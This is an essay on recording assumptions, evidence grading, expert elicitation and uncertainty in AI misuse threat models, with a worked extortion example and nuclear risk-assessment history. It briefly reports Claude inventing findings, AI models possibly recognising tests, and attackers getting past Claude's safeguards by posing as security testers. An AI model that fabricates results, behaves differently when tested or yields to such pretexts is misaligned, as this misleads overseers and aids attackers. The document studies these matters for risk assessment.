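An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the conclusion or the decision. The people writing the threat model check this by supposing the assumption is false and working out what would change. Dewar and colleagues did this with the assumption that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. They found that the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing, even though the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing for joint operations. By contrast, ineffective long-range weapons would have seriously undermined the Army's doctrine.

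Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), introduced the term "load-bearing" and distinguished it from vulnerability, which is how easily events could overturn an assumption. In the book's example of a dinner for two, the assumption that the other person is free that evening is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable are the most likely to cause nasty surprises.

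In the extortion case, the conclusion depends on A2. If the AI model adds nothing at the third step, the chance there falls back to 0.50 and the result is 13.5, below the threshold of 15. The result stays above 15 only if the AI model gets through more than one time in nine. The estimated rate is one in five, which a small test can easily fail to distinguish from one in nine.

Doubling the 200 attempts assumed in A1 raises the result to 32.4, which doubles the harm but doesn't change the decision. Reducing the number to 185 does change the decision, because the result falls just below 15. The developer therefore needs to know whether 200 is slightly too high as well as whether it is far too low.

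Threat modellers should also test assumptions in combination. If attempts double and the AI model adds nothing at the third step, the result is 27, so A2 no longer determines the decision. A3 makes no difference on its own but can change the decision in combination. Suppose a hired specialist would be as good at the third step as the AI model. As long as the AI model can do this step, hiring a specialist leaves the result at 16.2. If the AI model fails and the group hires a specialist, the result is still 16.2, because the specialist does the third step and the AI model still helps with the first two. A developer that saw the failed test and calculated 13.5 would wrongly decide against stronger safeguards.

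Errors can also occur together. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. If the estimate of the AI model's ability is too high at one step, the estimates at the other steps may well be too high too. Reducing any one of the first three chances with AI by 0.02 leaves the result above 15, but reducing all three by 0.02 brings it down to about 14.5.

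Once the developer knows which assumptions matter, it can act on them. Dewar distinguishes shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Someone with an unreliable car can have it repaired before the dinner or arrange to borrow a neighbour's. An AI developer could close accounts it links to extortion, which would help keep the number of attempts down. If its test result had been 13.5, it could still build the stronger safeguards and keep them ready in case a later test gave the opposite result.

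### Do these techniques improve judgment?

American intelligence agencies used structured techniques much more after the failure over Iraq. Artner and colleagues, who interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014, found that none of their agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few earlier studies had mixed results.

One of the best-known techniques is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists rival explanations and compares every piece of evidence with all of them. It is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Artner and colleagues describe a 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment in which it reduced this bias only among people without a professional intelligence background. A study from 2000 tested structured hypothesis testing on military analysts in two controlled experiments,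 and accuracy improved markedly in one but hardly changed in the other.

Later research has been no more encouraging. Dhami (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts either to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not. Across six experiments, including this one, the technique did little or nothing overall to improve the quality of judgments and may have done some harm.

Other techniques have also had disappointing results. According to Artner and colleagues, academic studies found that appointing a devil's advocate does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found in two experiments that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that the agencies use them to describe several possible futures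 rather than to predict which one will happen.

None of the experiments in their review tested the key assumptions check, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The analysis of competing hypotheses ranks explanations by how little evidence contradicts them, and so ignores useful evidence in their favour. The key assumptions check has no such scoring rule, so it may avoid this weakness. But people can treat it as a box-ticking exercise, a danger that Artner and colleagues see in structured techniques generally. Many analysts also told them that the techniques take too long.

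Their own pilot study is slightly more positive. In a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. The study can't show that the techniques were the reason, since analysts may have used them on subjects that already called for broader treatment. Some of these publications still didn't make their key assumptions clear to the reader. Readers can see little of an assumptions check in a finished paper unless someone publishes the list of assumptions.

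The evidence for assumption-based planning consists mostly of examples from the people who developed it. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised when RAND's team pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. The 1993 report used a weak test of success, which was whether planners found the method useful.

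Keeping a log lets later readers update the extortion estimate. If the authors write down that the group makes 200 attempts a year, a reader with new police data can correct the figure and recalculate the result, even if writing it down did nothing to improve the authors' original judgment. This is a better argument for a log than greater accuracy, which nothing above establishes.

### Proposals and practice in AI

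Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an entire safety assessment may become invalid when assumptions about an AI system's behaviour or its safeguards fail. They say that current approaches often don't document these assumptions systematically, which makes it impossible to verify the limits of a safety claim. Their own method, adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries, requires assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

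The most specific proposal comes from the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on. They suggest a system that tracks the assumptions behind every parameter in a risk model, the evidence for each assumption, and the confidence in it. The assumptions would cover how often attackers try, how much expertise each step requires, how well defences work, and how far an AI model's abilities turn into practical help. When new information arrives, the model's maintainers could see which assumptions it was most likely to have overturned.

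The information would come from sources such as threat intelligence, incident databases and records of how customers use an AI model. Jackson and colleagues note that using it depends partly on who has access to it and who has the authority and resources to act on it. In the extortion case, the developer can see what people ask its AI model to do, while the police know more about how many companies have received demands, so each would need the other's data to check A1 properly.

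The industry's own advice is less detailed. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies state the key assumptions in their cyber threat models, including the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and the abilities of different attackers, from novices to the most advanced groups. It also recommends that they define which vulnerabilities and intentions the model covers, and update the assumptions as new information comes in. The Forum's list of what goes into a threat model does not include a confidence level or an owner for each assumption. Without an owner, an assumption can easily stay out of date even when everyone agrees that it needs updating.

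Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 risk report that its AI models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This limitation points to something close to a load-bearing assumption. The log entry could read "AI models do not recognise tests often enough to change the results", and the warning sign could be a recognition rate above which the company would stop relying on the tests. Anthropic also claims in the report that its threat modelling is sufficient. That is an assumption too, but finding a warning sign for it is much harder.

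### The objection that a log can never be complete

A sceptic could argue that a log is worse than no log because readers will assume it is complete, when the most dangerous assumptions are the ones nobody thought to include. Supporters of the method partly agree. Dewar and colleagues write that it is "clearly not possible to know when you have them all".

They reply that the list improves with use, because each round of planning starts from the previous list and adds to it. They also think missing a few assumptions matters less than failing to spend time on the most important ones already found. Dewar adds that a list lets people who did not write the plan spot what is missing. He suggests presenting it with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages a newcomer to mention something obvious. He reports that some of the most critical assumptions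 have been found this way.

This answer works well when the authors share an assumption that outsiders do not. A network specialist who read the extortion log might object to A3 within minutes. The answer is weaker when a whole field shares the assumption. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' frameworks mostly concern AI models that help low-skilled attackers. These frameworks generally set no thresholds for use by highly skilled, well-funded groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm. The extortion threat model has the same gap, and a reviewer from another AI company might not notice it.

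Readers can allow for some of this incompleteness if they know which way it distorts the result. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may produce only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. For example, 16.2 leaves out every other criminal group, so the total number of extortions could only be higher. But an assumption missing from the log can distort the result in either direction. If the authors never considered that the police might arrest the group halfway through the year, 16.2 is too high.

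A log can also become too long to use. Dewar and colleagues give no exact limit but say that 2,000 important assumptions would clearly be too many. They recommend erring on the side of including assumptions, and removing important ones only with the authority of the organisation's leaders. In the extortion case, A4 does not affect the decision and would be an obvious candidate for removal. If the result were 13.5, however, A4 would become load-bearing, because an AI model that raised the chance at the last step from 0.50 to 0.60 would bring the result to 16.2.

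## Recording the evidence behind each step

The log for the extortion case gives only "a small internal test" as the basis for assumption A2, that the AI model gets the group to the valuable files one time in five, which is too little for readers to check. Suppose the AI model succeeded in two of ten attempts. Even if its true success rate were only one in nine, the point at which the developer's decision changes, it would succeed at least twice in ten attempts about 31 per cent of the time. Readers can work this out only if the log records the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

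An entry in the evidence record should therefore name the source, the date and the exact version of the AI model, describe the test conditions, give the result in raw numbers, and list what nobody tested. It should also explain why the evidence bears on this step of the threat model. If the ten attempts took place on a practice network that nobody was watching, they are weak evidence about a company with a security team.

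Jackson and colleagues sort the data that go into AI risk models into experiments, historical incidents and expert judgment.

### Experiments and evaluations

The cheapest experiments are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that developers run on different AI models. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are most useful for showing whether an ability exists, and much less useful for judging how likely or harmful its use would be. Experts at their workshop complained that developers have no common template for reporting results, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

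An uplift study comes closer to what a threat model needs, because it compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked with harmless materials on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

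A full entry for the trial could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Hong and colleagues, February 2026. Funders: the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation |
| Date of the trial | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| AI models | OpenAI: the GPT-4 series, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 added on 7 August. Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, with Opus 4.1 added on 18 August. Google: the Gemini 2.5 series |
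| Conditions | 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, working alone, after four hours of training in using AI. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers |
| Result | 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the central tasks |
| Not tested | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks into one project, studying between sessions, any later AI model |
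| Why it bears on the step | It measures directly whether AI helps a novice do the laboratory work, which many biological threat models treat as an obstacle |

The trial is good evidence that novices with these AI models seldom completed the central tasks under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Only nine people succeeded, and the result is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Readers may conclude that AI doesn't help if an entry records "no significant difference" without these figures.

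Other measures in the trial pointed to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people grew the cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They added this pooled analysis because so few people had finished, so the entry should label it as exploratory.

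The entry should also note changes to how the trial was scored. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because they could give participants only small volumes of DNA. They made the change before they knew who had used AI, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group. Without a note, though, someone comparing the paper with the registered plan might suspect that it had.

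The trial doesn't show how much later AI models help. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five days. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of worst-case risk from the most advanced AI. Anyone who cites the trial in late 2026 as evidence about current models is assuming that those models help novices no more than the models of mid-2025 did. The log should record this assumption with low confidence.

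The results don't carry over to other kinds of work either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology tasks done on a computer, where novices with AI models did far better than novices with only the internet. It reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate. This seems to be an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. Copying both percentages into the entry avoids the confusion.

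### Historical incidents

Incidents have the advantage of having happened outside a test. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of spies who used its AI model Claude to break into computer networks. An entry for it in the extortion record could read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic, which develops the AI model, November 2025 |
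| Date of the events | Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 |
| AI model | Claude, through the programming tool Claude Code. Exact version to confirm with Anthropic |
| Conditions | A group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. Its operators chose the targets, approved the main steps and got round Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers |
| Result | About 30 targets and a small number of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work |
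| Not known | How the group would have done without AI. How many similar campaigns failed, escaped notice or used other companies' models |
| Why it bears on the step | It is a real case of an AI model moving through company networks (step 3), though with skilled people in charge |

The campaign is strong evidence that AI models can break into networks outside tests, but poor evidence for the one-in-five rate in A2, because the extortion group has no skilled operators to correct the AI model's mistakes. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, including login details that did not work.

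It is also hard to say how much the AI contributed. The 80 to 90 per cent is a share of the work, and a group that lost its AI model might do the same work with ordinary hacking tools and more staff. In the invented extortion example, the group can expect 16.2 successes a year with AI, and an incident database would count all of them as AI-assisted. But the group would have managed 6 without AI, so the AI is responsible for only 10.2. Nobody outside the espionage group knows how often it would have succeeded without AI. Its earlier operations would be a rough guide if analysts knew how many people had worked on them and how often they had succeeded.

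Incident records are also a skewed sample. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found this when modeling nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes, but analysts also need the failures to work out a success rate. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they have noticed. The information also goes out of date quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them.

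### Counting and grading the sources

A threat model can cite several documents for a claim and still have only one piece of evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the 153-person trial and repeats the figure of 4.16 from the computer-based study. A threat model that cites the review alongside the two original papers has three references but evidence from only two experiments. The American agencies made a more serious version of this mistake in 2002, when they relied on many reports about mobile weapons facilities that came mostly from one man.

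A claim can also become broader as it is repeated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign to support the statement that AI is already increasing the level of cyber risk. One campaign with nothing to compare it with can't establish an increase, though the statement may well be true. The remedy is to trace every citation back to whoever ran the test or saw the event, and to list the other documents as repeats under the entry for that original source.

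Intelligence services in NATO countries grade their reports with a two-part code. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the information. F and 6 mean that the grader cannot judge. A doubtful story from a usually reliable source would get B4. The code is useful because graders must consider the source and the story separately and can admit ignorance. American officers who had never met Curveball could have graded him F, which would have warned the people drafting the estimate.

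The code has weaknesses that matter for AI threat models. A grade of 1 depends on the grader correctly judging that the confirming sources are independent, and a grader who counted the biosecurity review as confirmation of the trial would award it wrongly. A single grade also can't show that some claims in a document are more reliable than others. Anthropic is well placed to know what the spies typed into Claude, but less well placed to know what they took from their victims. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its AI models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. Threat modelers should grade these claims separately and write the reason beside each grade.

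The code's most serious gap is that it doesn't cover relevance. A grader might reasonably give the biology trial B2, meaning a usually reliable source and a probably true result. The trial would deserve the same grade in 2030, when the AI models it used will be five years old, so a grade can't replace the fields for model version and relevance.

### Running and recording an expert elicitation

Many steps have no suitable test or incident to use as evidence, so the authors have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues are a good example because the two papers describe the procedure in detail.

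The record should start with how the organisers chose the experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The record should include both numbers, because those who declined may have held different views. It should also list each expert's employer, funding and financial interests, because someone who sells network defences may gain from a high estimate of the danger and someone who works for an AI developer may gain from a low one.

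The exact question matters just as much. If the organisers ask whether AI could help criminals write malware, each expert will imagine a different AI model. Murray and colleagues avoid this by tying the question to a benchmark. They describe a task and ask the expert to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times in ten. They then ask, for example, how likely a crime group with full access to this model would be to develop a certain type of malware. The organisers used five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and five from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, so that the answers show how the danger grows as AI models improve.

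The experts followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answered alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the truth lay in that range. They also wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the answers in an online workshop, where experienced forecasters led the discussion, and answered again alone. The organisers combined only the second set of answers.

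For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 sets of answers. Murray and colleagues say a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, they did not ask about any step that attackers already completed at least 85 per cent of the time.

The record should keep every individual answer, since an average hides both disagreement and mistakes. Because Murray and colleagues kept the separate answers, they could report that one expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it, and that another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. They could also report that some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's view, as one would hope, while others hardly did.

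Even a well-run panel can be wrong. In a study accompanying the biology trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of novices would complete the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent without AI and 5.2 per cent with it. The trial was too small to show that AI has no effect, but the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were.

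### From the experts' answers to a risk estimate

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying four quantities:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step, as in the extortion case. The experts gave ranges rather than single figures, so the calculation has to carry the ranges through to the result instead of simply multiplying one number per step.

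The first stage is to turn each answer into a probability distribution, a curve that shows which values the expert considers more and less likely. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use Beta distributions, which always stay between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For quantities such as damage, they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. If the most likely damage is $2 million and the limits are $1 million and $9 million, the mean is $3 million, whereas someone who multiplied the experts' best guesses would use $2 million.

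The second stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one of the experts at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Using only one expert's values in each run matters because an expert who expects a great deal from AI at one step often does so at the others too. Mixing one person's high figures with another's low ones would produce combinations that neither believes.

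In seven of the nine scenarios, AI models as capable as those available in October 2025 raised the estimated damage compared with no AI. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. AI models that could solve every benchmark task raised the estimates further. None of the four quantities was the main cause in every scenario. In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimates fell at least slightly.

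Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They list many limits, including that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on. The models leave out new defences that companies might adopt and assume attackers have full access to an AI model without effective safeguards. They probably also miss rare but very large losses, because the experts gave ranges for the average damage rather than the worst case.

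The specialists who reviewed the starting values may also have accepted them too readily. Murray and colleagues tested this by secretly replacing three of twelve probabilities with false ones before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three false values. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

### The dispute over simulated experts

The nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked all of its estimates for implausible values. The finding about seven of nine scenarios is therefore based mostly on estimates from simulated experts.

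A practical reason to use simulated experts is that few people understand both AI and cyberattacks, and a full set of nine scenarios requires thousands of estimates. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts covered, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts responded sensibly to changes in the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences.

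The two groups agreed much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these gaps multiply, the increase in total risk that the human experts expected from AI was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The simulated experts also occasionally predicted less harm from a more capable AI model, which makes little sense when that model can do everything the weaker one can. Part of the fall in the two unusual scenarios occurred because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the starting values had, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing.

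Nobody knows the true figures, so none of this proves that the human experts were closer to the truth. Jackson and colleagues report that some participants at their workshop distrusted the method because it is new and has little evidence behind it, but that there was also strong interest in finding out whether it works. Their paper describes some recent results as promising, but it is not an independent assessment because three of its authors, including Murray, also worked on the cyber models.

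Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the AI models making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. In the cyber models, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the simulated estimates, and its Cybench score also set the level that counted as current AI ability. If an AI model's estimates of what similar models can do are wrong, asking it to play a different specialist is unlikely to correct them.

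Five simulated specialists should count as one source in the evidence record. They share the same training, and their close agreement may only mean that the roles were too similar. The entry should name the AI model and version and include the full instructions it received, and the estimates should be labeled as simulated wherever they appear. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before an uplift study begins and then comparing them with its results, which is a better test than comparing human and simulated experts with each other. Both groups could make predictions for the same study.

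## Separating the kinds of uncertainty

The range of results from Murray and colleagues' simulation reflects how unsure the experts were about the inputs. It doesn't include uncertainty from luck, from a formula that ignores how victims respond, or from attacks nobody thought of. These problems have different remedies, so the record should list them separately.

Nuclear regulators have worked on this for decades. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017) sets out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach. A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a calculation of how likely accidents are, based on the chances of smaller failures. The guidance divides uncertainty into two classes. Aleatory uncertainty comes from the randomness of events, and analysts can't reduce it by learning more about the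 system. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. When someone rolls a die they know is fair, their uncertainty about the result is all aleatory. If they instead suspected that the die was loaded, they would also have epistemic uncertainty, which they could reduce by rolling it many times.

### Chance

Suppose every figure in the extortion threat model is right. Multiplying the four steps gives each attempt a 0.081 chance of success, so 200 attempts a year would produce an expected 16.2 successes. The actual number would vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.081 × 0.919), or about 3.9. In roughly one year in three, the group would have fewer than 15 successes, the developer's threshold, even though the expected number is above it. A year with 12 extortions would therefore be weak evidence against the threat model.

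The standard deviation of 3.9 is correct only if the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because many companies use the same software and one flaw could expose them all. If attempts came in groups of four that always succeeded or failed together, the average would stay at 16.2 but the standard deviation would double to about 7.7. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several pieces of equipment at once.

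A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) already represents chance by including many possible sequences of breakdowns and human errors, so Drouin and colleagues concentrate on epistemic uncertainty. They divide it into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

### Parameter uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts express it as a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. In the extortion case, the estimated chance of choosing a suitable company is 0.45. If it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55, the expected number of extortions runs from 12.6 to 19.8. The result falls below 15 if the true chance is under about 0.42, so a fairly small error could change the decision. The record needs to include the range, its source, and whether the range is meant to contain the true value nine times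 in ten or nearly always.

Analysts should also record which inputs come from the same data. The second and third steps of the extortion each have a 0.60 chance of success. Suppose both figures came from one survey, and the true value for both is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.80. The chance of completing both steps is then either 0.16 or 0.64, which averages 0.40, whereas 0.60 × 0.60 is 0.36. The expected number of extortions rises from 16.2 to 18. Drouin and colleagues call this link between inputs the state-of-knowledge correlation. It matters to regulators because many of their limits apply to the mean result, which is too low if analysts treat linked inputs as independent.

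### Model uncertainty

Analysts can sometimes represent part of a system in several ways, none clearly more correct than the others. For example, nuclear engineers disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after they lose cooling. Analysts usually choose one approach and check whether a credible alternative would change the result.

In the extortion model, all 200 attempts have the same chance of success. But companies may learn to recognise the group's methods. If this halves the group's success rate after the first 100 attempts, it can expect 8.1 successes from the first hundred and 4.05 from the second, or about 12.2 in total, which is below the threshold. Readers could not see this from a range for the first step, because the range would not show that the formula treats the last attempt of the year exactly like the first.

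The record should therefore contain the rival structure, its result, and the reason for preferring the structure in use. For each source of model uncertainty, Drouin and colleagues want the reader to understand which part of the model is affected, which approach or assumption the analysts chose, how that choice affects the results, and whether it errs on the side of caution. They then label a source "key" if a credible alternative could change the decision. This is close to the test for load-bearing assumptions, and the assumption that companies don't learn meets it.

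The boundary between structural and parameter uncertainty depends partly on how the model is written. Modellers could add an input for how much companies improve, ranging from no improvement to a halving of the success rate, and the rival structure would then be one end of that range. According to the guidance, there may be no precise distinction in such cases. Either version is acceptable if readers can see the alternative.

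### Completeness uncertainty

Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the analysts left out. They may have omitted a risk knowingly, for example because they had no earthquake study for a plant or no accepted way to model poor management, or they may never have thought of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, complained that reactor risk assessments were too optimistic because they covered only damage to the core and ignored the used fuel stored in pools.

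In the extortion case, the group could bribe an employee instead of stealing a login. The threat model omits this route, so 16.2 is a lower bound, as long as the other figures are right and the bribes come on top of the 200 attempts. The record should name the omission and, if possible, put an upper limit on its effect. If the group could afford at most six bribes a year, the total would be no more than 22.2 even if every bribe led to a ransom. This wouldn't change the decision, so the authors could leave bribery out. If their main result were 12.2, however, the upper limit would be 18.2, and they would have to study bribery properly because the decision threshold lies between those two figures.

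Nuclear analysts use the same kind of bounding calculation for known omissions. They can't do this for unknown omissions, which regulators handle with safety margins. A developer could also use a safety margin by strengthening its safeguards when the expected number of extortions reaches 12 instead of 15.

### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty exists when experts can't agree on how a system works or how likely the different possibilities are. It overlaps with model uncertainty, but the usual remedy of taking a weighted average of the competing models doesn't work well here.

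Suppose half the experts give a 90 per cent chance that companies won't learn, and the other half give 20 per cent. The first view implies about 15.8 extortions and the second about 13.0, so the experts would disagree about the decision. Averaging their views gives 14.4, which hides the disagreement and, because it is below 15, looks like a reason to do nothing. The threat model should instead include both estimates, 16.2 if companies don't learn and 12.2 if they do, and note that their weighted average exceeds 15 only if the chance that companies won't learn is above about 70 per cent. Readers can then judge for themselves whether the chance is that high. The developer can also look for a choice that is tolerable in both cases, such as building the safeguards and switching them on if companies turn out not to learn.

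### What a single interval hides

Most of this could be combined into one interval. Taking the extreme values for the first step, both views on whether companies learn, and two standard deviations for chance would give roughly 3 to 28 extortions a year. That range makes it look as if almost nothing is known, and it doesn't show what to study next.

| Source of uncertainty | Entry in the record | What would reduce it |
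|---|---|---|
| Chance | Standard deviation of 3.9 if attempts are independent | Nothing, although data on shared software flaws would test the independence |
| Parameter | First step between 0.35 and 0.55, so 12.6 to 19.8 | Police files on the companies that similar groups chose |
| Model | About 12.2 if success halves after 100 attempts | Success rates early and late in past campaigns |
| Completeness | Bribery left out, worth at most 6 more | Interviews with investigators about how groups got in |
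| Deep | Experts disagree on whether companies will learn | Possibly nothing before the decision is due |

Even perfect knowledge of the first step would only narrow the combined interval to about 5 to 24. A developer that paid for the police files would think it had wasted its money, although it might have found out whether the expected number is above 15 if companies don't learn. The interval also includes luck, which doesn't matter for this decision because the threshold applies to the expected number.

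### The Reactor Safety Study

The American nuclear regulator learned about these distinctions partly from a public embarrassment. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on liability for nuclear accidents. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. An official study from 1957 had estimated how bad a large accident could be, but nobody then thought it possible to calculate how likely one was.

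WASH-1400 was an attempt to estimate the overall chance that a reactor core would melt. Its analysts used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. They put a probability on each failure and combined them. They studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100.

The regulator announced the findings confidently in a press release. It put the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant would be fatally injured in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The executive summary, written for a wide public, included the question of whether a nuclear plant could explode like an atom bomb.

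After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about WASH-1400, the NRC asked seven specialists to review it, including earlier critics and defenders. Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, led the group. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". WASH-1400 gave its results an uncertainty factor of 5, meaning that the true value might be five times higher or lower. The reviewers thought this factor was too small but did not have time to work out a better one. Lewis repeated on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think the risk itself was overstated or understated.

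One calculation shows how a precise-looking number can hide model uncertainty. The analysts wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance of all three failing is one in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred also disables the other two, the chance is one in a million. The analysts multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, or 500 times as much. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the independent case absurd as a lower limit, and would have preferred sensible bounds to a single number. The analysts also failed to carry this uncertainty through to the final result, which is one reason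 the error bounds were too narrow.

The reviewers also considered it impossible to list every accident sequence, and thought analysts should instead show that the omissions were small. They were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They found that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means, and so thought the predicted failure rates were lower than they were. The mean of a log-normal distribution, the type of skewed curve the analysts used, is about 1.6 times the median when the 90 per cent range runs from one fifth of the median to five times the median.

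### What the regulator withdrew and what it kept

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms in a policy statement, which is attached to a letter by Lewis (1979), a lawyer on its staff and not the chairman of the review. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the estimate of overall reactor risk reliable. A staff survey had found that the study played a substantive role in few licensing decisions, and that only three uses of it needed to be reconsidered. But most of the NRC's letters about the study had not properly qualified its uncertainties.

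The Commission still expected its staff to use parts of the study where the data were good enough, and it supported wider use of risk assessment. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a later official recalled that the decision nevertheless had a chilling effect on the staff.

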